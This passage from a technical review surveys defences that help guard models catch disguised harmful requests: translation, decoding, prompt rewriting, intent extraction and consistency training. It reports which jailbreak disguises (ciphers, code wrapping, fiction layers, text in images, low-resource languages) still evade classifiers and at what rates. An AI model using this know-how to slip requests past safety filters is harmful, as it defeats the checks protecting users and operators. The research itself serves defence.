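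The 13 wins slightly overstate translation's advantage, because the researchers picked the best pipeline after seeing the results and had more combinations of translator and classifier to choose from than direct classifiers. When they used the same multilingual classifier with and without translation, translation still won in 12 of 16 languages, so the extra choice explains little of the advantage.

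Translation helped more in languages with more text on the web and better machine translation. The researchers measured the amount of text using a collection of web pages with about 605 million documents in Russian and 280,000 in Amharic. Classifiers need the most help in low-resource languages, so translation can raise average performance while widening the gap between languages.

The translator may also refuse to translate. Llama 3.1 8B, a general model with safety training, refused to translate some of the toxic messages, so the classifier received the refusal instead of the message. Fine-tuning the model on translation reduced refusals in every language and raised AUROC in 11 of the 17, mostly high-resource ones. An operator could also flag refusals for review, since a refusal is some evidence that the message is toxic.

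The direct classifiers in this study are small models trained to detect abuse, so the results may not carry over to guard models that detect dangerous requests. One result is encouraging for larger models, because translating the text first made Llama 3.1 8B more accurate at judging toxicity in six of seven low-resource languages.

Upadhayay and Behzadan (2025), in *X-Guard*, built a guard of this kind for 132 languages. One component identifies the language, a second translates the text into English, and a 3-billion-parameter model writes an assessment and a verdict. They tested it on 500 English responses and on machine translations of them into the other languages. Accuracy was 97.20% in English and 70.38% across all 132 languages.

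The underlying responses are the same, so translation must account for nearly all of the 27-point drop. Upadhayay and Behzadan traced the low scores in several languages to specific translation failures. They had extended their translation model beyond the roughly 50 languages it originally covered, and it averaged 39.7 in the original languages and 19.1 in the added ones on BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation from 0 to 100.

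Some of the loss may come from translating the test responses out of English. X-Guard then translated them back, so its classifier could receive a damaged text even if its translator made no mistakes. A message written by a native speaker would avoid the first translation, but would contain slang and local references that translated English lacks.

Translation can also help with messages that mix languages. One test used 100 prompts, half of them harmful, that combined questions in Nepali, Persian, Maithili, Arabic and Vietnamese. X-Guard translated the questions one at a time and was 83% accurate, compared with 62% for Llama Guard 3 8B.

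### Decoding a message or only flagging it

A program can reverse Base64, hexadecimal or Morse code exactly, but it also needs a way to tell which text is encoded. For example, "Bake" is a valid Base64 string that decodes to three meaningless bytes, so a program that tried to decode every word would corrupt ordinary text. To prevent this, it could keep a decoded version only if the result looks like language, but it would still miss any code that its developers hadn't anticipated.

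The order of operations also matters, because a system that classifies a message before decoding it for the target model never checks the text the target receives. Schwarz (2025), in *Unvalidated Trust*, proposes treating decoded text as untrusted until a classifier has checked it again.

Another option is to flag text that looks abnormal without decoding it. Zychlinski and Kainan's filter flags a prompt that has too few characters per token. The threshold for GPT-4o's tokenizer is 2.92, so the "I have a dream" extract would pass in plain text (4.8 characters per token) but would be flagged in the Caesar cipher (2.1).

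They encoded about 20,000 English prompts in five ways: binary, Base64, a Caesar cipher, reversed text, and letters replaced with similar-looking digits and symbols. With four tokenizers, the filter's accuracy on each encoding was between 99.1% and 99.8%. It worked on texts as short as about three tokens, so it can scan a long message in small windows to find an encoded passage. The filter adds almost no computation, because the target model has to tokenize the message anyway.

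These figures measure whether the filter can distinguish encoded prompts from plain ones. The prompts aren't labeled for harm, so flagging a harmless encoded prompt, such as a bread recipe, counts as a correct detection. The researchers, who work for the software security company JFrog, also seem to have chosen the thresholds using the same prompts they used to measure accuracy. Real traffic contains web addresses, tables of numbers and fragments of code, which may also have few characters per token. A filter that wrongly flagged even 0.4% of harmless messages would flag 4,000 in every million.

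Even undisguised Chinese and Arabic look abnormal on this measure, so Zychlinski and Kainan add a check that uses the tokenizer of GPT-2, an older model trained mostly on English. This tokenizer splits the three characters of "你好吗" ("How are you?") into six tokens, which together contain more characters than the original text. The extra characters identify the text as non-Latin, and the filter exempts it. Zychlinski and Kainan did not test encoded Chinese or Arabic.

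An older filter uses perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model predicts a text. A perplexity of 1,000 means the model predicted each token, on average, only as well as if it had picked at random from 1,000 tokens. Text with a random-looking suffix has very high perplexity, while a fluent request doesn't.

Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026), in *Breaking the Assumptions*, audited this and other defences using 100 fluent jailbreak prompts from public sources. The perplexity detector caught none of them at any of five thresholds, across six target models. The resulting 3,000 records reuse the same 100 prompts, so they are weaker evidence than 3,000 different prompts would be.

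A filter for abnormal text could also select the few messages that need to go through a decoder. The classifier would then check the decoded text, so a message wouldn't be blocked automatically for having an unusual form.

### Rewriting the prompt

In 2024, several groups tried to protect target models by rewriting prompts. Yung, Dolatabadi and colleagues (2024), in *Round Trip Translation Defence against Large Language Model Jailbreaking Attacks*, translated each prompt through three languages unrelated to English, then back to English. They tested this on PAIR, an attack in which one language model keeps rewording a request until the target complies. The defence cut PAIR's success rate against Vicuna, an open model, from 98% to 26%.

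The target model also received rewritten versions of harmless prompts. When Yung and colleagues put 500 school mathematics problems through the same process, GPT-4's correct answers fell from 435 to 357. Mathematics problems are a severe test because a small change to a number or condition can spoil them, but losing 18% of the correct answers is a serious drawback for a step that applies to every user.

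In the defence proposed in *Defending LLMs against Jailbreaking Attacks via Backtranslation* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2024), the target model answers the user's prompt, and another model reads only the answer and infers what the user probably asked. The target then receives the inferred request. If it refuses, the system withholds the original answer. The paper calls the inference step "backtranslation", though the term usually means translating a text back into its original language.

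An attacker controls the wording of the prompt but has less control over the answer, so a request inferred from the answer is usually plainer than the prompt. Using the inferred request raised the share of PAIR attacks that failed against Vicuna-13B from 8% to 94%, compared with 80% when the system paraphrased the prompt. The share fell from 94% to 56% when the attack ran against the defended model. Wang and colleagues used only 50 harmful requests and counted an attack as a failure unless a judge rated the answer 10 out of 10 for harm, so partly harmful answers counted as successful defences.

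In *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing*, Ji, Hou and colleagues (2024) combined several ways of rewriting a prompt. Their system can correct the spelling, put verbs in the past tense, substitute synonyms, translate the prompt into French, summarise it, paraphrase it or reformat it. A small network chooses which rewrites to apply. The target model answers each version, a judge labels each answer as a refusal or not, and the user receives one of the answers with the majority label.

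Pratap and colleagues object that this approach contradicts itself when the harm is in the meaning, because every rewrite that preserves the meaning also preserves the harmful request. Rewriting can break an attack that depends on an exact string of characters, but not a harmful request written in fluent language.

Their results fit this argument. Jailbreaks succeeded 13.33% of the time with no defence and 16.00% of the time with semantic smoothing. The rise is small enough to be chance, so the audit gives little reason to think that smoothing makes models less safe, but smoothing did not help either. Only Phi-4 and Granite 4.1 could have improved, because the other four models had refused every prompt without a defence. Phi-4's jailbreak rate rose from 24% to 32%, and Granite 4.1's rose from 56% to 62.5%.

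Canonicalization only needs to remove the disguise, not the harmful request, because a downstream classifier may recognise the request better in plain wording. The audit did not test this arrangement, f(C(x)), because semantic smoothing sends the rewritten prompts to the target model and takes a vote on the model's answers. No separate classifier reads the rewritten prompts.

Yung and colleagues offer some support for the reply. After round-trip translation, attack prompts were 6% to 7% shorter and had almost 20% fewer words outside a list of 3,000 common English words. They argue that common words make the harm easier to detect. However, they too measured target models' answers, so they could not tell whether the new wording made the harm easier to detect or merely stopped the attack from working.

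### Extracting the intent

Summarising a request removes more disguise than rewording it does. *SAID* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) has the target model reduce a prompt to one sentence stating what the user wants, ignoring any story, examples or formatting. If the prompt is longer than 500 tokens, the system splits it and summarises each part. It then puts a short phrase such as "Can I" in front of each summary and sends it to the target. If the target refuses any of them, the system blocks the whole prompt. Otherwise the target answers the original prompt.

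The target model thus acts as its own classifier, and C only has to produce a sentence that the model can classify. A judge rated answers from 1 (safe) to 5 (very harmful) across six kinds of attack. On Vicuna-7B, the average rating was 4.34 with no defence, 2.73 when the system paraphrased the prompt, and 1.05 with SAID.

The difference was largest on DeepInception, which hides a request in layers of fiction. Paraphrasing left the fiction in place, and the score rose slightly from 3.68 to 3.88, whereas with SAID it fell to 1.00. This supports the reply to the audit. However, SAID also added the short phrase and the rule that one refusal blocks everything, so extraction doesn't explain the whole improvement.

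Intent extraction can easily make harmless text look harmful, because summaries leave out context. If a model summarises "How should I attack a castled king?" as "The user wants to attack a king", a chess question reads like a threat. SAID lowered the average quality rating of Vicuna-7B's answers to a test set of ordinary requests only slightly, from 3.84 to 3.76 out of 5. This test probably understates the problem, because ordinary requests rarely contain alarming words or fictional settings.

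In Chen and colleagues' comparison on Llama 2, an earlier intent-based method called Intention Analysis reduced the harm score to 1.00 but also lowered the quality rating from 4.06 to 2.41. SAID scored 1.03 for harm and 4.00 for quality. The models in these tests all date from 2023, so it is unclear how much current models would gain.

### Making the request visible to the guard

The July 2026 study *Blind, Not Weak* tests the idea on guard models. Zhang and colleagues built a system with two steps before the guard. In the recovery step, the target model transcribes any text in an image. In the decoding step, it restates the request in one or two plain sentences without answering it. The guard then classifies the restatement, and if it passes, the target model answers the original request. An optional third step, re-screening, also gives the guard the text from before decoding and blocks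 the request if the guard flags either version.

They evaluated the system on the study's eleven attacks, six with images and five with text. The harmless controls came from OR-Bench-Hard, a set of benign requests that resemble harmful ones, so the false-alarm rates below are much higher than an operator would see on ordinary traffic.

The next table shows the results for the image attacks at each step, with WildGuard as the guard and Qwen2.5-VL-7B as the target. The figures for decoding and re-screening are calculated from the reported changes.

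| What WildGuard reads | Attacks blocked | Benign requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Only the text accompanying the image | 9% | 0% |
| A word-for-word transcript | 92% | 69% |
| The transcript, reworded but not decoded | 42% | 46% |
| The transcript, decoded into a plain request | 69% | 48% |
| Both the transcript and the decoded request | 95% | At least 69% |

Transcription caused nearly all of the improvement. WildGuard can't read images, so before transcription it had almost nothing to classify. After transcription, it blocked 92% of the attacks but also 69% of the benign requests, because it classifies these as harmful in plain text too.

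Rewording the transcript then lowered the guard's blocking rate for attacks by 50 percentage points. The transcript contained 79.6% of the important words from the original request, and the reworded version only 25.0%. This drop in word overlap overstates the loss of meaning, since some of the missing words would have been replaced by synonyms, but the guard evidently relied on the original words. Decoding to a plain request kept 39.6% of the important words and recovered about half of the lost detections.

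The audit's objection and the reply to it therefore apply in different situations. Rewriting the text in a readable form helps a guard a great deal if it can't read the original, but if it can, rewriting is more likely to remove evidence than to reveal it.

How much transcription increased false positives depended heavily on the guard. It raised Llama Guard 3's flagging rate by 70 percentage points on attacks and only 9 on benign requests, but raised Qwen3Guard's by 80 and 70. GuardReasoner-VL, which can read images, gained just 17 points on attacks. Transcription had similar effects with InternVL3-8B as the target, but that model tended to copy the transcript when asked to reword it, so the evidence for the separate effects of rewording and decoding comes from one target model.

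Text attacks need no transcription, so only decoding can help the guard. Decoding helped with formal notation and rare languages, but it made attacks using program code more successful. Llama Guard 3 blocked almost all of the code-wrapped requests before decoding but only 21% afterward, while WildGuard stayed at about 27%. The restatement removed clues that Llama Guard 3 had used, though some of those clues may have been only the presence of code. Attacks using code succeeded 36% of the time with a guard alone, 52% with decoding and 32% with re-screening.

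With WildGuard, decoding did reduce the share of benign text requests that ended in a refusal, from 79% to 68%. But it raised the share for benign requests in images from 17% to 57%, because the guard could now read them.

### Eleven attacks together

The next table shows two rates for Qwen2.5-VL-7B: the ensemble success rate of all eleven attacks on 100 harmful requests, and the share of benign requests refused by either the guard or the target. With no guard, these rates were 89% and 25.8%.

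| Guard | Success, guard alone | Success, with decoding | Success, with re-screening | Benign refused, guard alone | Benign refused, with decoding | Benign refused, with re-screening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 77% | 68% | 43% | 48.2% | 62.3% | 83.3% |
| Qwen3Guard | 75% | 68% | 50% | 49.3% | 62.0% | 83.2% |
| GuardReasoner-VL | 84% | 71% | 63% | 65.2% | 59.2% | 84.7% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 66% | 78% | 49% | 29.0% | 33.2% | 35.5% |
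| ThinkGuard | 79% | 81% | 58% | 44.3% | 47.2% | 61.8% |

Even the strongest guards with decoding let 68% of the requests through under at least one attack, which is no better than the 66% for Llama Guard 3 on its own. Blocking the image route helped less than the step-by-step results suggest, because many of the same requests still got through as code or in an image that scattered the words across a grid.

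Re-screening lowered the attack success rate for every guard, but it usually caused a sharp rise in refusals of benign requests. None of the 30 configurations (five guards, two targets and three set-ups) brought ensemble success to 40% or less while refusing under 70% of benign requests. Llama Guard 3 came closest to a reasonable compromise, with re-screening cutting the attack success rate from 66% to 49% and raising refusals of benign requests by only 6.5 percentage points.

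Whether decoding or re-screening works better depends on one attack, which hides requests in code. With it included, and after correction for multiple comparisons, decoding significantly improved results in none of the ten pairs of guard and target, while re-screening did so in eight. Without it, decoding helped significantly in nine pairs and re-screening in only two. A system that already detects requests hidden in code could therefore benefit much more from decoding than the table indicates.

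Zhang and colleagues tried several ways to improve the trade-off between missed attacks and false alarms. Changing the guards' thresholds reduced one only by increasing the other. Rewording the decoding instruction reduced ensemble success from 45% to 28%, but raised refusals of benign requests from 63.5% to 78.5%. Adding semantic smoothing to the full system with one guard lowered success to 30%, but the system refused 84% of benign requests. The two defences failed on mostly different requests, so combining them seems worth testing with more guards.

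All 30 configurations screened only the prompt. An output classifier could still catch a harmful answer written in ordinary language, however the request was disguised, so the 68% is not the failure rate of a system that checks both the prompt and the answer.

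## Training classifiers to ignore form

Invariance training teaches a classifier to give the same output for different forms of the same content, whereas canonicalization changes the text that the classifier reads. A classifier trained this way needs no translator or decoder once it is running. However, its developers must choose which transformations to train on, and an attacker can choose others. The method's value therefore depends largely on whether training on some forms also helps the classifier handle forms it was not trained on.

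### Transformed examples and consistency penalties

Data augmentation adds transformed copies of labelled examples to the training set. If the correct label for "How do I bake bread without yeast?" is "safe", the developer adds Welsh and Base64 versions with the same label. Training then reduces the average of

ℓ(f(T(x)), y)

over all examples and transformations, where ℓ measures how far the classifier's score is from the correct label y.

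A consistency penalty needs no labels. It adds to the training loss whenever equivalent texts get different scores, for example by |f(x) − f(T(x))|.

Suppose a classifier gives a harmful message a harm score of 0.95 in English and 0.30 in Welsh. Augmentation pushes the Welsh score towards 1, because the message is labelled harmful. A consistency penalty only pushes the two scores together, so it would be just as low with both at 0.30 as with both at 0.95.

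Both methods assume that the transformation preserves the label. If a translation loses the harmful part of a request, augmentation trains the classifier to label a harmless text as harmful, and a consistency penalty pushes the classifier to give similar scores to two texts that should score differently.

Augmentation can also leave large gaps, as Oblakov and colleagues found when they trained their guard on several transformations but not on text typed in the wrong keyboard layout.

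### Choosing a score to agree on

Pinneri and Louizos trained their six guard models with a consistency penalty and no safety labels. For each answer, they collected the guard's safety scores p₁, …, pₙ on a set of paraphrases, calculated a single target p̂ for the set, and trained the guard to reduce

L = (1/n) Σ |p_i − p̂|

Suppose three paraphrases have safety scores of 0.20, 0.40 and 0.96. With a threshold of 0.5, the guard rates two of them unsafe and one safe. If the target is the mean, 0.52, the loss is

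(0.32 + 0.12 + 0.44) / 3 ≈ 0.29

Training pulls all three scores towards 0.52, so one very high score is enough to turn two unsafe verdicts into safe ones.

Before training, paraphrasing flipped many of the guards' confidently unsafe ratings but very few of their confidently safe ones, so averaging raises low scores more often than it lowers high ones. The training procedure also recalculates the target from the guard's current scores, so a rise in the scores raises later targets. Nothing in the loss stops this drift, because a guard that gave every text a score of 0.99 would have a loss of zero.

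Pinneri and Louizos's solution is a skew-aware target, which depends on which scores look like outliers. The method first converts each score to log-odds. It then calculates Bowley's skewness from the three quartiles:

B = (Q₃ + Q₁ − 2Q₂) / (Q₃ − Q₁)

A positive value means that the scores have a longer tail towards the safe end, so the method sets a low target, such as the 25th percentile. A negative value means that the longer tail is towards the unsafe end, so the method sets a high target, such as the 75th percentile. If the scores are roughly symmetric, the method sets the target at about the 40th percentile.

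In the example, the log-odds are −1.39, −0.41 and 3.18. Interpolating between them gives quartiles of −0.90, −0.41 and 1.39, so B is about 0.57. The target is the lower quartile, which converts back to a score of 0.29.

| Target | Value | Loss | Verdict at the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.52 | 0.29 | Safe |
| Median | 0.40 | 0.25 | Unsafe |
| Skew-aware | 0.29 | 0.29 | Unsafe |

The skew-aware rule treats the outlier as the mistake. If a guard misses a harmful answer in most wordings and catches it in one, the rule may treat the single low score as the outlier. It can then set a high target, which trains the guard to miss the answer in every wording.

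To check accuracy, the researchers used BeaverTails, a set of questions and answers with human safety labels. Training with the mean lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7% for the three larger guards and 1.3% for the three smaller ones. The median had similar effects, while the skew-aware target raised accuracy by 2.75% and 2.36%. (These are relative changes, not percentage points.)

With the mean as the target, some guards no longer rated any answer confidently unsafe, which Pinneri and Louizos attribute to a bias towards calling everything safe. But average F1 on BeaverTails fell only from 0.716 to 0.712, so the drift was limited and the guards still detected harm. At least one small guard apparently rated no answer confidently safe either, which suggests that its scores had clustered in the middle of the range.

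### Fewer flips, but which verdicts?

Training with the skew-aware target cut each guard's average label flip rate by 45% to 81%. Llama Guard 3 8B had the smallest relative improvement, from 44.53% to 24.66%, and ShieldGemma 2B had the largest, from 34.99% to 6.54%. Average accuracy rose from 66.3% to 67.9%, a relative gain of about 2.5%. Five guards became more accurate, and Granite Guardian 2B became very slightly less accurate.

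The average flip rates are hard to interpret because they weight the three confidence groups equally, and training can move answers between the groups. Pinneri and Louizos's test of temperature scaling shows how much this can matter. Temperature scaling divides every log-odds value by a constant, so it can't change any verdict at a threshold of 0.5. Even so, ShieldGemma's flip rate in the ambiguous group fell from 50% to 3%.

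With the constant of 5 used for ShieldGemma, a score of 0.98 becomes 0.69. Many stable answers that had counted as confidently safe therefore moved into the ambiguous group and lowered its flip rate. Consistency training also changes scores, so some of the 45% to 81% may come from regrouping. Counting flips across all answers would be a better measure.

ShieldGemma 2B also shows that a consistent classifier can be inaccurate. After training, it had the lowest average flip rate of the six guards, but its accuracy on BeaverTails was only 49.12%. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) reports that 57.4% of the responses in that test set are unsafe, so flagging every response would have been more accurate.

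Individual examples show the same problem. Training changed Llama Guard 3 8B's scores for "Don't let anyone in" and "Prevent any unauthorized access" from 0.21 and 0.90 to 0.12 and 0.44. The guard now labels both sentences "unsafe", which seems wrong for an ordinary security instruction. In another pair, a statement about displaying a foreign flag scored 0.21 before training and its pirate version 0.85. Training narrowed the difference from 0.64 to 0.12, but the new scores, 0.56 and 0.44, are still on opposite sides of the threshold.

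Training had mixed effects on calibration, which is how closely a guard's scores match the actual share of safe answers. In a well-calibrated guard, about 80% of answers that score 0.80 are safe. Calibration error fell by 35% for the smaller Llama Guard and 28% for the larger one, but rose for both Granite Guardians, from 0.047 to 0.089 and from 0.087 to 0.127.

### Styles that were not in the training data

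The training paraphrases were fairly ordinary rewordings. Pinneri and Louizos tested whether the gains extended further by using their four distinctive styles, including legalese and pirate talk, none of which appeared in training. The table shows label flip rates in percent, before and after training.

| Guard model | Confidently unsafe | Ambiguous | Confidently safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 84.85 → 27.27 | 91.30 → 82.26 | 13.26 → 17.04 |
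| Llama Guard 3 8B | 58.33 → 37.04 | 84.21 → 74.58 | 6.47 → 10.04 |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 2B | 27.27 → 16.67 | 88.08 → 78.39 | 49.44 → 30.29 |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 8B | 20.00 → 16.67 | 68.94 → 72.03 | 18.90 → 26.85 |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 54.55 → 25.00 | 90.70 → 56.34 | 11.52 → 10.18 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 42.31 → 18.18 | 84.44 → 55.96 | 9.69 → 3.97 |

Fourteen of the 18 rates fell, so some of the benefit carried over to new styles. But three of the four increases were among confidently safe answers, which probably make up most of the data. Suppose Granite Guardian 8B rated 1,000 answers confidently safe and 20 confidently unsafe both before and after training. At the rates in the table, flips among the safe answers would rise from 189 to about 269, while flips among the unsafe ones would fall from 4 to about 3. An average that weights the groups equally would hide most of this increase.

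These extra flips are from "safe" to "unsafe". They may be a side effect of the cautious target, which tends to lower scores and so leaves harmless answers closer to the threshold. An operator would see them as false alarms on answers written in an unusual style.

### A wider range of transformations

The January 2025 system in *Constitutional Classifiers* relies on augmentation. Sharma and colleagues wrote a constitution, a list of plain-language rules describing harmful and harmless topics, and used a language model to write requests and answers about each topic. They translated and paraphrased these texts, varied the instructions preceding them, applied known jailbreak techniques, and combined these changes.

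The researchers tested the trained classifiers on 5,681 jailbreak attempts built with techniques and transformations absent from the augmentation. To ensure that the attempts still carried the original request, they kept only those that produced a suitably similar answer from a version of the model without safety training. Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone refused 14% of the attempts, while the system with classifiers on both input and output refused more than 95%.

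This is strong evidence that the whole system coped with unfamiliar attacks, but weaker evidence that a classifier learned to ignore form. The transformations were new only to the input classifier, because the output classifier reads the model's answer, which may be in ordinary English however strange the prompt was. The output classifiers did better on the unfamiliar attacks than on the familiar ones. Sharma and colleagues suggest that some unfamiliar jailbreaks made the model's answers worse, and that these answers looked more suspicious. All the attempts also sought answers to the same ten questions about chemical weapons.

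The input classifier's instructions also require it to flag some conversations because of their form. It must flag any conversation that tries to teach the model a cipher, regardless of the message's content, and any conversation it finds completely unintelligible. So if the classifier blocks a message in an unfamiliar cipher, that isn't evidence that it understood the message.

In a separate experiment, Sharma and colleagues augmented the training text with more and more kinds of transformation. They used a quarter of the usual amount of text and measured the share of attacks the classifiers caught at a fixed false-positive rate. They plot the results as a curve and describe the trend only as a general increase, so the experiment is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size. It also doesn't show whether variety itself helped or whether some of the added transformations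 happened to resemble the test attacks.

Larger input classifiers also had a smaller gap between familiar and unfamiliar attacks. At the same false-positive rate, including the harmless examples written from the constitution improved robustness by more than 40%.

Difficult technical text remained a problem. The classifiers wrongly flagged 1.50% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a general-knowledge test, but 26.05% of the graduate-level chemistry questions in GPQA.

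Human attackers spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more on an earlier prototype, which was also trained on augmented data. None of their 113 reports answered all ten target questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model. One of the two main strategies behind the best reports was to reword a harmful question so that it sounded innocent, though some of these rewordings did not preserve the question's meaning.

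### Harmful and harmless text in every language

Translating only harmful examples creates a new shortcut. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which presents an open guard model for prompts, reports that an early design did this. The guard learned to treat non-Latin script itself as a sign of harm, and it flagged the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" with almost complete confidence.

Training only on English had caused the opposite problem, with the guard missing many more harmful prompts after translation. The developers therefore translated both harmful prompts and matched harmless ones into 46 languages. Each harmless prompt keeps the topic and much of the alarming vocabulary of its harmful partner but has a legitimate purpose, such as legal or historical research. In the English data, harmful and harmless prompts also use the same role-play frames and encodings. The guard is thus trained on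 examples where the form changes but the correct label stays the same, and on examples where a change of purpose reverses the label.

The developers tested the guard on PolyGuardPrompts, the PolyGuard team's 17-language benchmark. The table shows results for the 0.8-billion-parameter version. The last column, in percentage points, resembles the harm gap, but the harmful and harmless prompts were not matched.

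| Language group | Harmful prompts missed | Harmless prompts flagged | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.3% | 22.1% | 77.6 |
| European languages | 1.0% | 16.2% | 82.8 |
| Chinese, Japanese and Korean | 1.4% | 22.5% | 76.1 |
| Arabic | 2.0% | 22.9% | 75.1 |
| Hindi | 5.8% | 68.5% | 25.7 |
| Thai | 8.7% | 62.7% | 28.6 |

In most languages the guard did about as well as in English, although it flagged too many harmless prompts in every language. In Hindi and Thai it caught more than 90% of the harmful prompts, but only by flagging about two-thirds of the harmless ones. The 4-billion-parameter version still flagged 60.7% of the harmless Hindi prompts and 52.6% of the Thai ones, and the developers call their fix partial.

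The developers blame thin coverage, partly because only 28.7% of the training prompts in Indian languages are harmful, compared with 45.4% in English. This is a little puzzling, because a guard that used language as a shortcut should then rate Hindi prompts as safer, not more dangerous. Differences in the quality of the harmless examples seem just as plausible an explanation, and the developers recommend adding more and cleaner harmless examples for Hindi.

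Quality is hard to maintain when machines translate harmful text. One translation model refused in Swahili, and the refusal entered the data as a harmless example. Another produced repetitive loops in more than 27% of its Yoruba output. The developers added filters for both problems. They also had a language model check whether translations kept the original intent. In an Amharic trial, it rejected 29 of 30 translations that manual review found accurate, so they turned that check off for Amharic, Hausa and Yoruba. PolyGuardPrompts includes none of these languages, so the table doesn't show how the guard handles them.

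### Thirteen languages for a hundred

Translating training data into every language is expensive, and the translations are worst in the languages where a guard most needs improvement. *CREST* (Bansal and Mishra, 2025) trained a guard on 13 languages and relied on similarities between languages to cover 100.

Bansal and Mishra based their guard on XLM-R, a model trained on ordinary text in 100 languages. They translated a set of prompts into all 100 languages, ran the translations through XLM-R, and averaged the resulting activations to get one point per language. They grouped the points into eight clusters and chose one or two training languages from each. They then translated about 30,000 labelled safety examples into the chosen languages and trained XLM-R to classify them. A boundary between safe and unsafe text learned in one language should also work in another language with similar activations.

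Bansal and Mishra tested whether CREST's safety training carries over to new languages by using 11 low-resource languages that were absent from that training, including Sinhala, Hausa, Javanese and Pashto. They report that the larger version of CREST, with about 0.5 billion parameters, outperformed other guard models of similar size and was competitive with some much larger ones.

The test has two weaknesses. Its non-English benchmarks are machine translations, which may resemble the translated training data more closely than native speakers' messages would. Several of the benchmarks, such as HarmBench and StrongREJECT, contain only harmful requests, so they don't measure false alarms.

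The languages were not new to the whole system, since XLM-R had already been trained on text in all of them. The method depends on that earlier training, so it is unlikely to work for a newly invented cipher.

### Hindi answers and other shortcuts

Lenin and colleagues, who developed HaloGuard 1.0, later built an output guard that scores an answer token by token. They trained the multilingual version on about 1.06 million conversations in 17 languages, including Hindi. Its average F1 on the responses in PolyGuardPrompts was 83.1, compared with 78.1 for the best earlier guard tested with the same labels.

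It still missed 22.2% of the harmful Hindi responses, compared with 4.6% in English. Each language has the same 1,709 conversations, about 284 of which contain a harmful response, so it missed about 63 in Hindi and 13 in English. The false-positive rate was also higher in Hindi, at 12.8% compared with 4.7%, so lowering the threshold to catch more harmful responses would add to an already larger number of false alarms.

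These results are probably optimistic. None of the test conversations appear in the main training set, but the team wrote additional training data based on the guard's failures on this same benchmark.

Training a classifier in a language therefore doesn't guarantee that it will work equally well in that language. In Hindi, HaloGuard's prompt guard mostly errs by flagging too much, while its output guard misses much more than it does in English.

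Lenin and colleagues also found a shortcut in their English output guard. They tested it on 332 pairs of answers, one safe and one unsafe, to the same prompt. The first version flagged only the unsafe answer in 13.9% of pairs. In the rest, it flagged both or neither, which suggests that it was classifying the prompt and largely ignoring the answer.

Their first attempts to fix this show how training on pairs can go wrong. In one, the safe and unsafe answers came from different language models. Accuracy on the pairs rose from 13.9% to 88%, but average F1 on six ordinary benchmarks rose by only 0.16 points. The guard had probably learned in part to recognise which model wrote each answer. In another attempt, the team relabelled 19,033 borderline answers as safe without adding similar unsafe ones. False positives halved, but recall fell by 17 points because the guard began to classify whole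 topics as safe.

The team then used the same model to write both answers in each pair, fine-tuned the guard on these pairs, and averaged the weights of the original and fine-tuned versions. Average F1 rose from 72.8 to 83.6.

### Stating the intent before the verdict

Another approach is to train a classifier to state what the user wants before it judges the request. For a question about killing a Python process, it might write "The user wants to stop a program" and then label the prompt safe. This resembles the intent extraction in SAID, but here the classifier writes the summary itself and learns from summaries written by people.

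Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026), in *Paved with True Intents*, collected 1,724 such summaries for 1,275 difficult prompts. They chose prompts that an earlier set of classifiers had given a probability of harm between 0.35 and 0.65. About 70% of the prompts were adversarial, so the training data are mostly requests whose form is misleading.

They tried several ways of using the summaries. The simplest was to train a model to write the intent and then the label, which clearly outperformed training on the same labels alone. Using the same labels for both mattered because the new annotators agreed with the dataset's original labels on only 72% of prompts, so the gain could otherwise have come from better labels.

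A second stage taught the model to prefer the human summary to a worse one. Some of the rejected summaries led to the wrong verdict, while others led to the right verdict but misdescribed what the user wanted. This stage improved the results further.

The best method used reinforcement learning, in which the model tries several answers and receives a reward for each. An answer with the wrong label got no reward, and the reward for a correctly labeled answer depended partly on how faithfully its stated intent matched the human summary. The resulting 8-billion-parameter classifier had the highest average F1 across five benchmarks of all the systems tested, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 used without special training. The language model that judged faithfulness agreed with an expert on 74% of a sample of 100, compared with 80% agreement between two people.

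Three of the five benchmarks are connected to the classifier's development. One comes from the same larger dataset as the training prompts, and the researchers used other parts of two more to choose between versions of their models. None of the five includes the same request before and after a transformation, so the higher F1 doesn't show how often a paraphrase or translation would change the verdict. Running the label-only and intent-writing versions on matched pairs would test this directly.

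### Training the target model instead

Developers can also apply consistency training to the target model. They record how the model responds to a plain request, then train it to respond the same way when the request is disguised, whether the response was a refusal or an answer to a harmless request. As with guards, the method copies mistakes. If the model answers a harmful request in plain English, it learns to answer the encoded version too.

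Intent-aware training gives a classifier a better basis for its decisions, but requires human summaries and labels. Consistency training of a target model changes that model's refusals and answers, and can use its own responses as the standard. It would not change the label flip rate of a separate guard classifier used with the model.

The results from Ferrao and colleagues, Bansal and Mishra, Pinneri and Louizos and the two HaloGuard projects are for classifiers, but the 95% reported by Sharma and colleagues is for a whole system, including refusals by the target model. Their smaller experiment, on a sample of prompts from their human attackers, separates the effects of the classifiers from those of the model's safety training. Attacks succeeded about 16% of the time against a model without safety training and 14% against one with it. Adding an input classifier reduced the success rate to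 2%, and adding an output classifier reduced it to 0.5%. In this sample, at least, the classifiers reduced the success rate far more than the target model's safety training did.

There is also some evidence that training a target model against particular attacks leaves it vulnerable to attacks in other forms. Claude v1.3 refused every role-play attack in tests by Wei and colleagues but still answered harmful requests in Base64. Before turning to classifiers, Sharma and colleagues fine-tuned a model on successful attacks, but the improvement did not reliably carry over from ordinary text to code. Neither case used consistency training, which might generalise better because it covers harmless requests as well as harmful ones. A fair test would train a target model and a classifier on the same transformations, then compare them on a form that neither had seen.

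## Proofs of impossibility and attackers who adapt

Canonicalization and invariance training both depend on developers anticipating the forms a message might take, and an attacker can look for a form they missed. Theorists have proved that no filter, meaning a classifier that blocks what it flags, can remove that possibility under certain assumptions about the model and the filter. How much the proofs matter in practice depends on how well those assumptions fit real systems.

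### Any output could be a disguise

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, consider a filter that reads only a model's output. Their argument has three premises:

1. When a user asks, the model can apply any reversible transformation g to its output.
2. If a text x is forbidden, then g(x) is forbidden too whenever the user knows how to reverse g.
3. The filter does not know which transformations the user can reverse.

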